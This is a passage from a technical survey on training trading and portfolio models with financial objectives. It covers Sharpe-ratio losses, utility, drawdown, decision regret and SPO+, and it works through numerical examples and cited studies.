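The asset's return determines whether training raises or lowers the position. The last factor, the derivative of tanh, shrinks as the position approaches its limit, from 0.86 at a position of 0.38 to 0.01 at 0.995. A day on which the network takes a position near the limit therefore changes its weights very little, even if the position was wrong.

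### Why the batch has to be large

With squared error, a researcher can compute the gradient on a few observations at a time and average the results to get the gradient for the whole data set. This doesn't work for the Sharpe ratio, because the bracket above contains $\bar p$ and $\sigma_p$, which depend on every return in the batch.

Averaging the Sharpe ratios of small batches can reward a strategy that loses money. Suppose a strategy returns 0.1 and 0.3 per cent in one batch and −3 and 1 per cent in another. The first batch has an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so its ratio is 2. The second has a ratio of −0.5. The average of the two ratios is 0.75, but the four returns add up to a loss of 1.6 per cent.

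Short batches also give biased estimates. If returns are independent and normal, a Sharpe ratio computed from five returns overstates the true ratio by 25 per cent on average, and one computed from 63, the number of trading days in a quarter, overstates it by about 1 per cent. Noise is a larger problem than bias, because an annual Sharpe ratio estimated from one quarter has a standard error of about 2, several times larger than most ratios worth finding.

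Wood and colleagues avoid both problems by treating all the returns in a batch as one long track record and computing a single ratio from it. Each batch has 64 sequences of 84 days. The first 21 days of a sequence only warm up the network's memory and don't count towards the loss, which leaves 4,032 daily returns, or 16 years. The standard error is then about 0.25. (They also add a penalty for the worst periods.)

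They chose the Sharpe ratio partly because, with a fixed number of returns, raising it is the same as raising the t-statistic. They argue that this steers the network away from strategies whose profit comes from a few lucky days. But the usual cut-off of 2 applies to a strategy chosen before looking at the data. An optimiser that adjusts thousands of parameters to raise the t-statistic can push it above 2 even on pure noise.

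Large batches take a lot of memory, because software that calculates gradients has to store the intermediate results for every observation. Wood and colleagues avoid this by going through the data twice. On the first pass, the network computes the portfolio returns in small pieces and keeps only the sum of the returns and the sum of their squares, which are enough to calculate $\bar p$ and $\sigma_p$ for the full batch. On the second pass, the program applies the gradient formula with these values to each piece and adds up the results. This gives the exact full-batch gradient but requires running the network twice.

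The two-pass calculation is exact only if the network gives the same outputs on both passes. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, must switch off the same parts on both passes. Layers that mix information between observations in a piece, such as batch normalisation, can't be used. A further safeguard sets a minimum for the variance, since a batch of nearly constant returns would otherwise produce an enormous ratio and gradient.

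### One ratio for the portfolio or one per asset

A researcher with many assets must also decide whether to combine them before or after computing the ratio. Wood and colleagues combine first. Koshiyama, Blumberg and colleagues (2020), in *QuantNet*, built a network to trade 3,103 assets in 58 stock markets and combined afterwards. For each asset, they compute the Sharpe ratio of the network's trades over a window of $k$ days. They average these ratios over the assets in a market and then over the markets:

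$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N_m}\sum_{j=1}^{N_m} SR_{m,j},$$

where $M$ is the number of markets and $N_m$ the number of assets in market $m$. At each step they draw a random set of markets and a random date.

This suits their data because markets differ in size and trading days, and Koshiyama and colleagues didn't want any one market to dominate. A single portfolio would give a market with hundreds of shares more influence than a market with ten.

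Averaging the assets' separate Sharpe ratios ignores diversification. Suppose the network trades two assets with equal volatility and a ratio of 0.5 on each. The combined portfolio has a ratio of 0.71 if the two streams of profit are uncorrelated, but only 0.5 if they are perfectly correlated. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so training on it does not favor the better portfolio. It also does not help the network divide capital between the assets, because doubling every position in one of them leaves that asset's ratio unchanged. Each ratio is also computed over a short window, which brings back the bias and noise of small batches, although averaging over thousands of assets removes some of the noise.

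A forecast doesn't need a low squared error to earn the maximum profit. Forecast B in the previous section had three times the squared error of forecast A and still earned the largest possible profit. Koshiyama and colleagues justify the Sharpe loss partly by saying that a low squared error is necessary but not sufficient for maximum profit, and they are wrong that it is necessary.

### The missing scale

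Doubling all the positions does not change the Sharpe ratio, even after costs proportional to the amount traded, so training on the ratio does not determine the size of the parameters.

Consider the simplest case, a linear rule $w_t = \theta \cdot x_t$, where $x_t$ is the list of inputs. Multiplying $\theta$ by any positive number $c$ multiplies every position by $c$, so $\mathcal{L}(c\theta) = \mathcal{L}(\theta)$. Differentiating with respect to $c$ and setting $c = 1$ gives

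$$\theta \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta) = 0.$$

The gradient is always at right angles to the parameter vector. By Pythagoras, a step of size $\epsilon$ then makes the vector longer:

$$\lVert \theta - \epsilon \nabla\mathcal{L} \rVert^2 = \lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \epsilon^2 \lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}\rVert^2 .$$

In this simple case, plain gradient descent lengthens $\theta$ over time and never shortens it. The gradient is inversely proportional to the length of $\theta$, so each step changes the portfolio less as the parameters grow, and training slows down. Squared error doesn't cause this growth, because a forecast of the wrong size has a larger loss.

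Chapados and Bengio (2002) encountered a worse version of the problem in *Cost Functions and Model Combination for VaR-based Asset Allocation using Neural Networks*. Their network recommended an amount $y_{i,t}$ for each asset. A formula then scaled all the amounts together to give the portfolio a chosen value at risk, a loss that it should exceed only with a small, fixed probability. They trained the network on the average profit per unit of value at risk, which is close to a Sharpe ratio but measures risk by a forecast made before the trade.

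Because the formula rescales the portfolio every month, only the proportions between assets in the network's output mattered, and the output's length had no effect. Chapados and Bengio plotted the loss for a portfolio of stocks and bonds and found that it was lowest along a half-line of equally good outputs extending from the origin, rather than at a single point. This could cause "severe divergence problems" when training with standard optimisation methods.

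Their solution was to add a penalty for outputs whose length differs from a preferred value $\rho$:

$$\frac{\phi}{2T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_i y_{i,t}^2 - \rho^2\Big)^2 .$$

The example with stocks and bonds uses $\rho^2 = 0.9$ and $\phi = 0.1$. An output of (0.3, 0.4) has a squared length of 0.25, so the penalty pushes it outwards. Multiplying both numbers by about 1.9 brings the squared length to 0.9 and the penalty to zero without changing the final portfolio. The plot of the penalised loss has a clear minimum, in the same direction from the origin as before.

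For their experiments on the sectors of the Toronto stock index, Chapados and Bengio preferred a different penalty, the squared distance between the network's outputs and the sectors' weights in the index. This penalty also fixes the scale of the outputs, but it pulls their proportions towards those of the index. A network trained this way partly tracks the index, so its results don't isolate the effect of the trading objective.

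Limiting positions with tanh only partly fixes their scale. Tanh is almost a straight line for small outputs, so doubling the outputs roughly doubles the positions and hardly changes the Sharpe ratio. It flattens for large outputs, so as the parameters grow, positions that varied in size move toward fully long or fully short.

### Rules without a slope

Some of the most common position rules can't be put inside the network unchanged. An investor who buys on every positive forecast holds the same position whether the forecast is 0.5 or 0.6 per cent. A small change in the parameters usually leaves that position the same, so the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing. The position jumps at a forecast of exactly zero, so the gradient doesn't exist there. The decile rule has the same problem, because a stock's position changes only when it moves into or out of the top or bottom tenth.

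The usual remedy is a smooth approximation. Dorion and Bengio (2003), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent on a Portfolio Management Training Criterion*, trained a network to trade options by comparing its own price estimate $\hat m$ with the market price $m$. Instead of buying whenever the estimate was higher, the network traded in the direction

$$\tanh\big(\alpha(\hat m - m)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a parameter that training adjusts along with the others. The larger $\alpha$ is, the closer the function comes to a hard rule, and the fewer observations have a useful gradient. With a price gap of 0.5, the slope is 0.79 when $\alpha = 1$ and 0.002 when $\alpha = 10$. A second smooth switch held back trades whose expected gain didn't cover a fixed fee.

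Portfolio constraints raise the same issue. Suppose an investor may hold at most 1 unit, long or short, and the program cuts off anything larger. Raw outputs of 1.5 and 3 both become 1, and the gradient is zero at both. With several assets and constraints, a standard approach is to replace a forbidden portfolio with the nearest permitted one. Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, note that this maps many different outputs to the same point on the boundary of the permitted set, so the gradient is zero in the directions that separate them.

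Their alternative starts from a permitted portfolio $u_0$ that lies strictly inside the limits. If the network puts out a portfolio $u$, draw a straight line from $u_0$ to $u$. Let $q(u)$ be the point where the line meets the boundary, or $u$ itself if $u$ is permitted. The layer then returns

$$u_0 + r\big(\lVert u - u_0\rVert^2\big)\,\big(q(u) - u_0\big),$$

where $r$ is a function that starts above zero and rises towards 1 without reaching it. In the example with one asset, take $u_0 = 0$ and $r(s) = (1+s)/(2+s)$. A raw output of 1.5 becomes a position of 0.76, and a raw output of 3 becomes 0.91. The two remain distinct, and the slope is positive everywhere, so training can still correct an output that is far too large. Schneider and Kuhn prove the general version: different outputs always give different portfolios, and the layer creates no false stopping points wherever it is differentiable.

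The drawback is that the portfolio never quite reaches the boundary of what the constraints allow, where the best portfolio often lies. For example, when short selling is forbidden, the best choice may be to hold none of a particular stock. The network can bring that holding close to zero only by making its raw outputs very large, and any limit on its parameters leaves it holding a little of every stock.

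### Learning from one return at a time

The differential Sharpe ratio measures how much the latest return changes a running estimate of the Sharpe ratio, so a trader can update a model after every new return instead of waiting for a batch. Moody and Saffell proposed it with two colleagues in *Performance functions and reinforcement learning for trading systems and portfolios* (1998) and later used it in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*.

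The method keeps two moving averages, $A$ for returns and $B$ for squared returns. After each new return $R_t$,

$$A_t = A_{t-1} + \eta\,(R_t - A_{t-1}), \qquad B_t = B_{t-1} + \eta\,(R_t^2 - B_{t-1}).$$

The number $\eta$, for example 0.05, sets how quickly the averages forget the past. The running Sharpe ratio is $S = A/\sqrt{B - A^2}$. Write $\Delta A_t$ and $\Delta B_t$ for the two differences in brackets. For small $\eta$ the ratio changes by about $\eta D_t$, where

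$$D_t = \frac{B_{t-1}\,\Delta A_t - \tfrac12 A_{t-1}\,\Delta B_t}{\big(B_{t-1} - A_{t-1}^2\big)^{3/2}}$$

is the differential Sharpe ratio.

Start from the six months of the first section, whose returns average 0.5 and whose squared returns average 3.17. The running ratio is 0.293. (It was 0.27 before, because that calculation divided by $n-1$.) Now a seventh month returns 2 per cent. Then $\Delta A = 1.5$ and $\Delta B = 0.83$, so

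$$D = \frac{3.17 \times 1.5 - 0.25 \times 0.83}{2.92^{3/2}} = 0.91 .$$

With $\eta = 0.05$, the formula gives a new ratio of 0.293 + 0.046 = 0.339, and recalculating from the updated averages gives the same figure. If the month had lost 2 per cent instead, $D$ would have been −1.63, so a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size, as in batch training.

The trader learns by changing the parameters in the direction that increases $D_t$, treating the old averages as fixed. The slope of $D_t$ with respect to the new return is $(B_{t-1} - A_{t-1}R_t)/(B_{t-1}-A_{t-1}^2)^{3/2}$, which turns negative when the return exceeds $B_{t-1}/A_{t-1}$. In the example, this threshold is 6.3 per cent, the same as the batch formula gives for the six months. The online method thus pushes returns in the same direction as the batch method, but each update uses a single, noisy return.

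Moody and Saffell trained simple linear models on the Sharpe ratio to go long or short the S&P 500 each month, using 84 financial and economic series as inputs. To let the models adapt to changing markets, they retrained them every year from 1970 to 1994 on the preceding 20 years of data, starting from the previous year's parameters.

### Yesterday's position

Trading costs link each decision to the one before. If an investor who pays $c$ per unit traded holds $w_t$ of a single asset, the next return is

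$$p_{t+1} = w_t\,r_{t+1} - c\,\lvert w_t - w_{t-1}\rvert .$$

The position $w_t$ also affects the following period's cost, $c\,\lvert w_{t+1} - w_t\rvert$. If three successive positions are 0, 0.5 and 1, a small change in the middle one makes one trade larger and the other smaller by the same amount, so the total cost stays the same. If they are 0, 1 and 0, cutting the middle one by 0.1 saves 0.2$c$. The gradient therefore penalizes brief reversals but not steady changes.

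A network needs information about its current holdings to take these costs into account, so Moody and Saffell feed the previous position back in as an input, and Chapados and Bengio feed back the previous recommendations. Such a network can learn to choose the position that requires less trading when two are equally profitable. Chapados and Bengio's system can't do this perfectly, because the formula that scales the portfolio to its risk target doesn't account for the investor's previous holdings.

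The feedback makes training harder. If $w_t = F(\theta; x_t, w_{t-1})$, the parameters affect today's position directly and also through yesterday's:

$$\frac{dw_t}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial w_{t-1}}\,\frac{dw_{t-1}}{d\theta}.$$

Yesterday's position depended on the position of the day before, so the last term contains another such sum, and so on back to the first day. Chapados and Bengio calculate the whole chain with backpropagation through time, which starts at the last month and works backwards. Koshiyama and colleagues, whose network carries information about past returns from day to day, stop after $k$ days. This saves computer memory but ignores any effect that takes longer to appear. Moody and Saffell, who train their model online, carry the derivative $dw_{t-1}/d\theta$ forward from one period to the next without working backwards.

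### Slow progress and local optima

Dorion and Bengio combined most of these elements in 2003. They trained on the Sharpe ratio by gradient descent, with smooth trading rules, costs and positions that carried over from day to day. They proved that ordinary backpropagation gives a valid estimate of the gradient in this setting. The proof doesn't establish where training ends up, and they expected training to reach a local optimum, where no small change improves the result even though a better solution exists elsewhere. They added random noise to the network's price estimates to help it explore.

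In practice the Sharpe ratio rose very slowly, even with the best learning rate they found. They then tried conjugate gradient descent, which usually needs fewer steps, but it quickly got stuck. They suspected local optima but did not rule out a mistake in their code. The program also needed a lot of memory because it had to keep a copy of the network's calculations for every time step. A computer with one gigabyte could handle no more than 1,164 options on five stocks.

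This was an early report on unfinished work, and its memory limit came from the hardware of the time. The local optima are a longer-lasting problem, but the Sharpe ratio alone doesn't cause them. With a linear position rule and no costs, the ratio has one best set of proportions and no other local maximum. Hidden layers, tanh limits and feedback introduce extra optima, and a neural network trained on squared error can have them too.

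Training progress is still slow and noisy for newer networks. Because the validation Sharpe ratio can jump by luck from one check to the next, Wood and colleagues track a moving average that gives the newest value a weight of 0.45. They stop training after 50 checks without an improvement of at least 0.001 in this average.

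## Profit, utility and decision regret as training objectives

A high Sharpe ratio is most valuable to an investor who can borrow, because borrowing turns small, steady gains into large ones. An investor who can't borrow, or who fears large losses more than ordinary volatility, may want to train the model on a different objective. *Just what are we optimizing, anyway?* (1998), a paper on automated trading, describes an unsuitable optimisation criterion as one of the field's most common and most easily corrected mistakes.

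### Two strategies and seven measures

The table compares six years of invented returns from two strategies, with a riskless rate of zero. Utility here is the average return minus $\gamma/2$ times the variance, where $\gamma$ is the investor's risk aversion.

| | Steady | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly returns (%) | 3, 5, −1, 4, 4, 3 | 30, −20, 25, −10, 20, 15 |
| Average profit (%) | 3.0 | 10.0 |
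| Final wealth from 100 | 119 | 161 |
| Utility with γ = 3 (%) | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Utility with γ = 5 (%) | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.57 | 0.54 |
| Omega ratio | 19 | 3 |
| Maximum drawdown (points) | 1 | 20 |

Bold has the higher profit and final wealth, and Steady has the higher Sharpe ratio. Bold also has the higher utility up to a risk aversion of about 4.1, above which Steady's is higher.

An investor who can borrow at the riskless rate can hold Steady at five times the size. It then averages 15 per cent a year with a worst year of −5 per cent, which beats Bold on every line of the table. Without borrowing, the choice depends on the investor's risk tolerance, which the Sharpe ratio does not measure.

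### Profit, log wealth and utility

Average profit, $\frac1n\sum_t w_t r_{t+1}$, is the simplest objective and ignores risk. Doubling the positions of a profitable strategy doubles its profit, so training has no best solution unless positions are limited. With a limit, the best position is always at the limit, even when the forecast is weak.

Log wealth is the average growth rate of the investor's capital,

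$$\frac1n\sum_t \log(1 + w_t r_{t+1}).$$

Log utility rewards compounding and penalises large losses severely, since a loss of 50 per cent takes a gain of 100 per cent to repair and a loss of 100 per cent counts as minus infinity. Unlike the Sharpe ratio, it determines how much to hold, but that amount can be alarmingly large. For Bold's six years the best position is about 2.6 times the investor's capital, which would have lost more than half the money in the second year. The best position also depends on the average return, which nobody knows precisely. An investor who overestimates it by a factor of two will hold about twice the right amount, which reduces the growth rate to roughly zero.

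Mean-variance utility,

$$U = \bar p - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\sigma_p^2,$$

lets the investor choose the penalty for risk. Multiplying all positions by $k$ gives $k\bar p - \frac{\gamma}{2}k^2\sigma_p^2$, which is highest at $k = \bar p/(\gamma\sigma_p^2)$, where utility equals $SR^2/(2\gamma)$. Investors who can scale their positions freely will therefore rank profitable strategies by Sharpe ratio, whatever their risk aversion. Utility and the Sharpe ratio can disagree when there are limits on borrowing or position size.

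If the variance in the utility function comes from a forecast made before each trade, the objective is a sum over dates, so small batches give unbiased gradients and training does not need the large batches described in the previous section. But like the Sharpe ratio, utility still penalises unusually large gains as well as losses.

### Drawdown, Omega and tail losses

Some other criteria count only losses as risk. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak in cumulative profit. With $P_t$ for the profit up to date $t$,

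$$\text{MaxDD} = \max_t\Big(\max_{u \le t} P_u - P_t\Big).$$

Maximum drawdown matches what many investors fear, but it depends on the order of the returns. If Bold's two losing years had come one after the other, its drawdown would have been 30 points instead of 20, and every other number in the table would have stayed the same. Maximum drawdown also provides poor gradients for training, because only the returns between one peak and one trough affect it.

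The Omega ratio divides total gains by total losses:

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_t \max(p_t, 0)}{\sum_t \max(-p_t, 0)} = 1 + \frac{\bar p}{\text{average loss}},$$

where the average loss counts profitable periods as zero. Omega therefore resembles a Sharpe ratio with losses in place of volatility. It treats one loss of 30 per cent like thirty losses of 1 per cent, and it becomes infinite when a flexible model finds positions that never lose money in training. The Sortino ratio, which divides the average by the root mean square of the losses, gives large losses more weight.

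The usual tail-loss criterion, conditional value at risk at 95 per cent, is the average loss over the worst 5 per cent of periods. Ten years of monthly data contain only six such months, so a model can easily overfit to them. Holding nothing reduces both tail loss and drawdown to zero, so a training objective that uses either measure must also reward profit.

### When only the sign matters

An investor who wants the highest average profit and can hold at most one unit, long or short, should be fully long when the expected return is positive and fully short when it is negative. Skouras (1998), in *Risk Neutral Forecasting*, drew the consequence for forecasting: any forecast with the same sign as the expected return is as good as the expected return itself. The matching training criterion is

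$$\min_\theta \; -\frac1n\sum_t r_{t+1}\,\mathbf{1}\big[f_\theta(x_t) > 0\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula describes an investor who is either long or out of the market, but an investor who can also go short would choose the same parameters.

The sign of the expected return can differ from the more likely direction. In one of Skouras's examples, an asset gains 10 per cent with probability 0.2 and loses 0.1 per cent with probability 0.8. A forecast of a fall is right four times out of five, but trading on it loses money on average because the expected return is +1.92 per cent.

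A misspecified model may still get the sign of the expected return right. Skouras takes an expected return of $x_2(x_1 - 0.5)^3$, with $x_2$ always positive, and a forecasting model $c + 0.1x_1$ in which only $c$ is adjustable. With $c = -0.05$, the forecast always has the correct sign, although its size is usually wrong. Least squares need not give this value. If $x_2$ is 1 and $x_1$ is spread evenly between 0 and 2, it gives $c = 0.525$, so the forecast is always positive and the investor always buys.

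The example depends heavily on the fixed slope. If least squares also estimates the slope, the fitted line in the same case crosses zero at $x_1 = 0.54$, close to the correct 0.5.

Skouras also compared the two methods on simulated daily returns whose weak dependence on the previous day's return matched that of IBM shares. The model was correctly specified, which favours least squares. These are the expected daily profits, in hundredths of a per cent, averaged over 10,000 simulations:

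| Days of training data | Trained on profit | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.66 | 1.64 |
| 500 | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| 1,000 | 1.83 | 1.85 |
| 2,000 | 1.95 | 1.98 |
| Best possible | 2.34 | 2.34 |

These results are close to a tie, since the difference between the two methods is always below 2 per cent. Both methods fall well short of the best possible profit. Skouras nevertheless considered the results surprisingly favourable to training on profit.

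Training on profit is also much harder computationally, because the all-or-nothing position rule has no useful gradient. Skouras replaced the rule with the smooth function $1/(1 + e^{-f/m})$, searched widely for the best parameters, then repeatedly cut $m$ by 15 per cent and searched again near the previous solution. On 2,049 daily IBM prices, this method found a slightly higher in-sample profit than a grid search over 24,381 points, in about a tenth of the time.

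### Decision regret

With many assets, the position rule is often an optimiser, a program that takes the forecasts and finds the best portfolio within the investor's limits. Let $w^*(f)$ be the portfolio it chooses when the forecasts are $f$, and $w^*(r)$ the portfolio it would have chosen had it known the returns $r$. Decision regret is the profit lost by acting on the forecasts:

$$\ell(f, r) = r\cdot w^*(r) - r\cdot w^*(f).$$

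Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed training on this loss. They wrote it in terms of costs, so it also covers problems such as planning delivery routes. The first term doesn't depend on the forecasts, so minimising regret is the same as maximising the profit from the optimiser's portfolios. The model still outputs forecasts, but they affect the loss only through the portfolios they lead to.

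Suppose two stocks return 3 and 1 per cent, and an optimiser puts all the money into the one with the higher forecast. Forecasts of 10 and 9 per cent are off by 7 and 8 points but lead to the right stock, so the regret is zero. Forecasts of 1.9 and 2.0 per cent are off by only about 1 point each but lead to the wrong stock, so the regret is 2 points.

With an optimiser like this, regret has the same problem as the hard trading rules of the previous section: its gradient is zero almost everywhere, as the survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) notes. Elmachtoub and Grigas replaced regret with a convex upper bound called SPO+. In terms of returns, it is

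$$\ell_+(f, r) = (2f - r)\cdot\big[\,w^*(2f - r) - w^*(r)\,\big].$$

The vector $2f - r$ is as far from the forecast as the actual returns are, but on the opposite side. In the example with two stocks, the loss is $\max(0,\, 2 - 2g)$, where $g$ is the forecast for the better stock minus the forecast for the worse one. The loss is 2.2 for the forecasts of 1.9 and 2.0, and falls steadily to zero as $g$ rises to 1, half the true gap. A training step raises the forecasts of assets that $w^*(r)$ holds in larger amounts than $w^*(2f-r)$ and lowers the others. Each step requires only one extra run of the optimiser per observation.

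Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, minimising SPO+ gives the true expected returns and therefore the lowest regret. Least squares also finds the true expected returns under these conditions, so this result is no reason to prefer SPO+. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) later bounded the regret that can remain when the SPO+ loss is close to its minimum.

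The theorem also assumes that returns are symmetric around their average. The returns on Skouras's asset are not, because it has rare large gains. For an investor who can hold one unit long or short, the constant forecast that minimises SPO+ is −0.05 per cent, so the investor shorts an asset with a positive expected return. The least-squares forecast is +1.92 per cent, which would lead the investor to buy. Many real strategies have skewed returns, although rarely to this degree.

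Elmachtoub and Grigas simulated returns for 50 assets from five inputs, using polynomials of degree 1 to 16, and fitted linear models to 100 or 1,000 observations. SPO+ led to lower regret than least squares only when the true relation was strongly curved, so that the linear models were badly misspecified. In a similar test with delivery routes, least squares was slightly better when the relation was linear or nearly linear and the data were noisy.

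### Gradients through a mean-variance optimiser

If the optimiser also weighs risk, its portfolio changes smoothly with the forecasts and training can use regret itself. Butler and Kwon (2021), in *Integrating prediction in mean-variance portfolio optimization*, use an optimiser that maximises

$$f\cdot w - \frac{\gamma}{2}\, w^\top \hat V w,$$

where $\hat V$ is an estimate of the covariance matrix, which contains the assets' variances and the covariances between them. Without constraints the solution is $w^* = \frac1\gamma \hat V^{-1} f$, so a change in the forecasts changes the portfolio by $\frac1\gamma\hat V^{-1}$ times as much. The chain rule multiplies this by the effect of the portfolio on realised utility and the effect of the parameters on the forecasts. For a linear forecasting model, Butler and Kwon solve the whole training problem in one formula.

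If the covariance matrix $V$ is known, the regret is

$$\frac{1}{2\gamma}\,(r - f)^\top V^{-1} (r - f),$$

which is squared error with weights. Take two stocks with equal variances and a correlation of 0.9. If the forecasts for both are 1 point too high, the regret is only a nineteenth of what it is when one is 1 point too high and the other 1 point too low. Squared error treats the two cases alike. The optimiser doesn't, because it sees a forecast difference between two nearly identical stocks as a chance to buy one and short the other at little risk.

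Constraints make the derivative harder to find. The standard method differentiates the optimality conditions, the equations that the best portfolio must satisfy. Consider two uncorrelated assets with 20 per cent volatility, a risk aversion of 5 and weights that must add up to one. The first asset's weight is

$$w_1 = \frac12 + \frac{f_1 - f_2}{2\gamma\sigma^2} = \frac12 + \frac{f_1 - f_2}{0.4},$$

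so raising its forecast by 1 percentage point moves 2.5 per cent of the portfolio into it. If short selling is forbidden and the weight has reached one, a further increase changes nothing and the gradient is zero. In larger portfolios, an asset that the optimiser firmly excludes likewise sends no gradient back to its forecast.

Butler and Kwon showed in simulations that regret training can help even when the forecasting model is correct. They simulated ten assets whose expected returns were linear in the inputs, and estimated the covariance matrix from 50, 100 or 200 observations. With 200 observations, regret training and least squares performed almost equally. With 100 or 50, regret training achieved significantly better utility out of sample despite less accurate forecasts, because it adjusted the forecasts to compensate for errors in the estimated covariance matrix. *The Decision Geometry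 of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026) bounds the regret caused by errors in that estimate.

### Results with exchange-traded funds

Nosaka, Ikeda and Takano (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning for Mean-Variance Portfolio Optimization via KKT-Based Reformulation*, compared four versions of regret training with two-stage training. They used monthly returns on funds that track eight national stock markets and on funds that track nine sectors of the S&P 500. Each month they fitted linear models to the previous 48 months, and all methods shared the same covariance estimates and final optimiser. These are the Sharpe ratios for 2016 to 2025, without subtracting the riskless rate:

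| Method | Countries | Sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, optimality conditions as constraints | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Regret, gradients through the optimiser | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Regret, formula that ignores the ban on short selling | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| SPO+ | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Two-stage, least squares | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Equal weights | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| S&P 500 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

Nosaka and colleagues propose the method in the top row, which finds the forecasting parameters and the portfolios together, with the optimality conditions as constraints. It did better than two-stage training for both sets of funds. But SPO+ did worse than two-stage training for the country funds, and the formula without the short-selling ban did worse for both sets.

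The top two methods minimise the same regret, so the gap between them comes from how they search for the solution and from a penalty that keeps the top method's parameters near a reference value. The standard error of each ratio is about 0.32, so the ranking is uncertain. In the country funds, the top method's turnover averaged 0.99 a month, compared with 0.30 for the gradient method, so trading costs would narrow its lead.

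In *Integrated Prediction and Multi-period Portfolio Optimization*, Linghu, Liu and Deng (2025) optimise holdings over several days with a penalty on turnover, carry out the first day's plan and then optimise again. Differentiating so many linked decisions is slow, so they differentiate one more step of a suitable search algorithm, taken at the best plan, which the step leaves unchanged. This gives the same gradient without building the full system of equations. To save time, they ignore how the parameters affect the holdings carried over from earlier days.

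The test covered seven funds holding stocks, bonds, commodities and gold from 2019 to 2024, with a trading cost of 0.02 per cent. Regret training raised the Sharpe ratio of a simple linear model from 0.71 to 1.05 and cut its turnover by a quarter, but raised the ratio of a larger neural network only from 1.24 to 1.33. The network's average return rose from 19 to 26 per cent a year, while its volatility rose from 16 to 19 per cent. With six years of data, the standard error of the Sharpe ratio is about 0.4, so the network's gain of 0.09 could easily be due to chance.

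### How regret training distorts forecasts

Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, looked at what happens to the forecasts themselves. They trained a neural network on 60 days of past returns to forecast the next day's returns for the stocks in the Dow 30 and the S&P 100, using data from 2010 to 2024. They varied the investor's risk aversion and the weight of regret relative to squared error, and repeated each experiment five times. The Sharpe ratios for the two pure losses were:

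| Risk aversion | Dow 30, squared error | Dow 30, regret | S&P 100, squared error | S&P 100, regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

Regret training did better in seven of the eight comparisons, but its forecasts were much less accurate. They overestimated the returns of stocks that the optimiser bought and underestimated the rest, and each stock's bias persisted throughout the test period. With squared-error training, the biases fluctuated around zero.

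Regret training produced extremely concentrated portfolios. When one stock could take up the whole portfolio, these portfolios always held one stock, even for the most risk-averse investor. Portfolios from the model trained on squared error held 1.4 stocks on average at the lowest risk aversion and 4.0 at the highest. When Lee and colleagues capped each holding at a tenth of the portfolio, the regret-trained portfolios always held ten stocks, the minimum possible.

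Lee and colleagues attribute the biases to the inverse covariance matrix in the gradient and call them "features, not flaws". The matrix can't be the whole explanation, because without constraints regret is a weighted squared error, which is lowest when the forecasts are correct. The constraints are a more likely cause. Once the portfolio holds the maximum allowed amount of a stock, raising that stock's forecast further changes neither the portfolio nor the regret, so training doesn't correct the exaggeration. Forecasts trained this way are unsafe to reuse with a different optimiser or different limits, and an investor who wants diversification has to impose it.

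### Risk-adjusted accuracy in economic forecasting

The choice between average and risk-adjusted performance also arises where nobody trades. Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, treats the advantage of one macroeconomic forecast over another as a return. If $L^B_t$ is the loss of a benchmark forecast in period $t$, such as its squared error, and $L^M_t$ is the loss of the model, the "return" from switching to the model is

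$$d_t = L^B_t - L^M_t.$$

The average of $d_t$ divided by its standard deviation is a Sharpe ratio for forecasts. If the differences are uncorrelated over time, this ratio times the square root of the number of periods is the Diebold–Mariano statistic, which is used in the standard test of whether two forecasts are equally accurate. Sortino ratios, Omega ratios and drawdowns of $d_t$ measure how badly the model can fail relative to the benchmark.

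Goulet Coulombe applied these measures to US forecasts made since 2007. For GDP growth one quarter ahead, several machine-learning models had a lower average squared error than the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The survey had much better Sortino and Omega ratios than most of the models because it rarely failed badly. For inflation, a neural network matched the survey on average squared error and beat it after adjusting for risk. Across the 48,000 monthly series in the M4 forecasting competition, the average and risk-adjusted rankings of methods broadly agreed.

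These measures all evaluate finished forecasts, most of which were fitted by minimizing squared error. Goulet Coulombe asks whether forecasts for users who especially dislike failures should be fitted with a different loss, but leaves the question open. Training on the forecast Sharpe ratio would retain a known flaw of that measure, since making a forecast slightly worse could raise the ratio in a period when the model beat the benchmark by an exceptional margin. The Sortino and Omega ratios avoid this flaw because a larger gain over the benchmark never lowers them.

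## When squared error and the Sharpe ratio give the same positions

On the training data, fitting a model to the trading result does at least as well for the investor as minimising squared error, which ignores how the forecast will be used. *Using a Financial Training Criterion Rather than a Prediction Criterion* (Bengio, 1998) supports this with a short argument about gradients. On new data, whether it still does as well depends on the model, and for a common kind of model the two methods lead to nearly the same positions.

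### Bengio's gradient argument

Bengio's trading system has two modules. A prediction module with parameters $\theta_1$ turns the inputs for each date into a forecast $y_t$, and a trading module with parameters $\theta_2$ turns the forecasts into positions. The financial criterion $C$ measures the result of the trades. Bengio used log wealth after costs as $C$.

In separate training, the researcher chooses $\theta_1$ to minimise squared error, freezes it, and then chooses $\theta_2$ to maximise $C$. After that, no small change in $\theta_2$ can improve $C$. But a change in $\theta_1$ still might, because its effect on $C$ is

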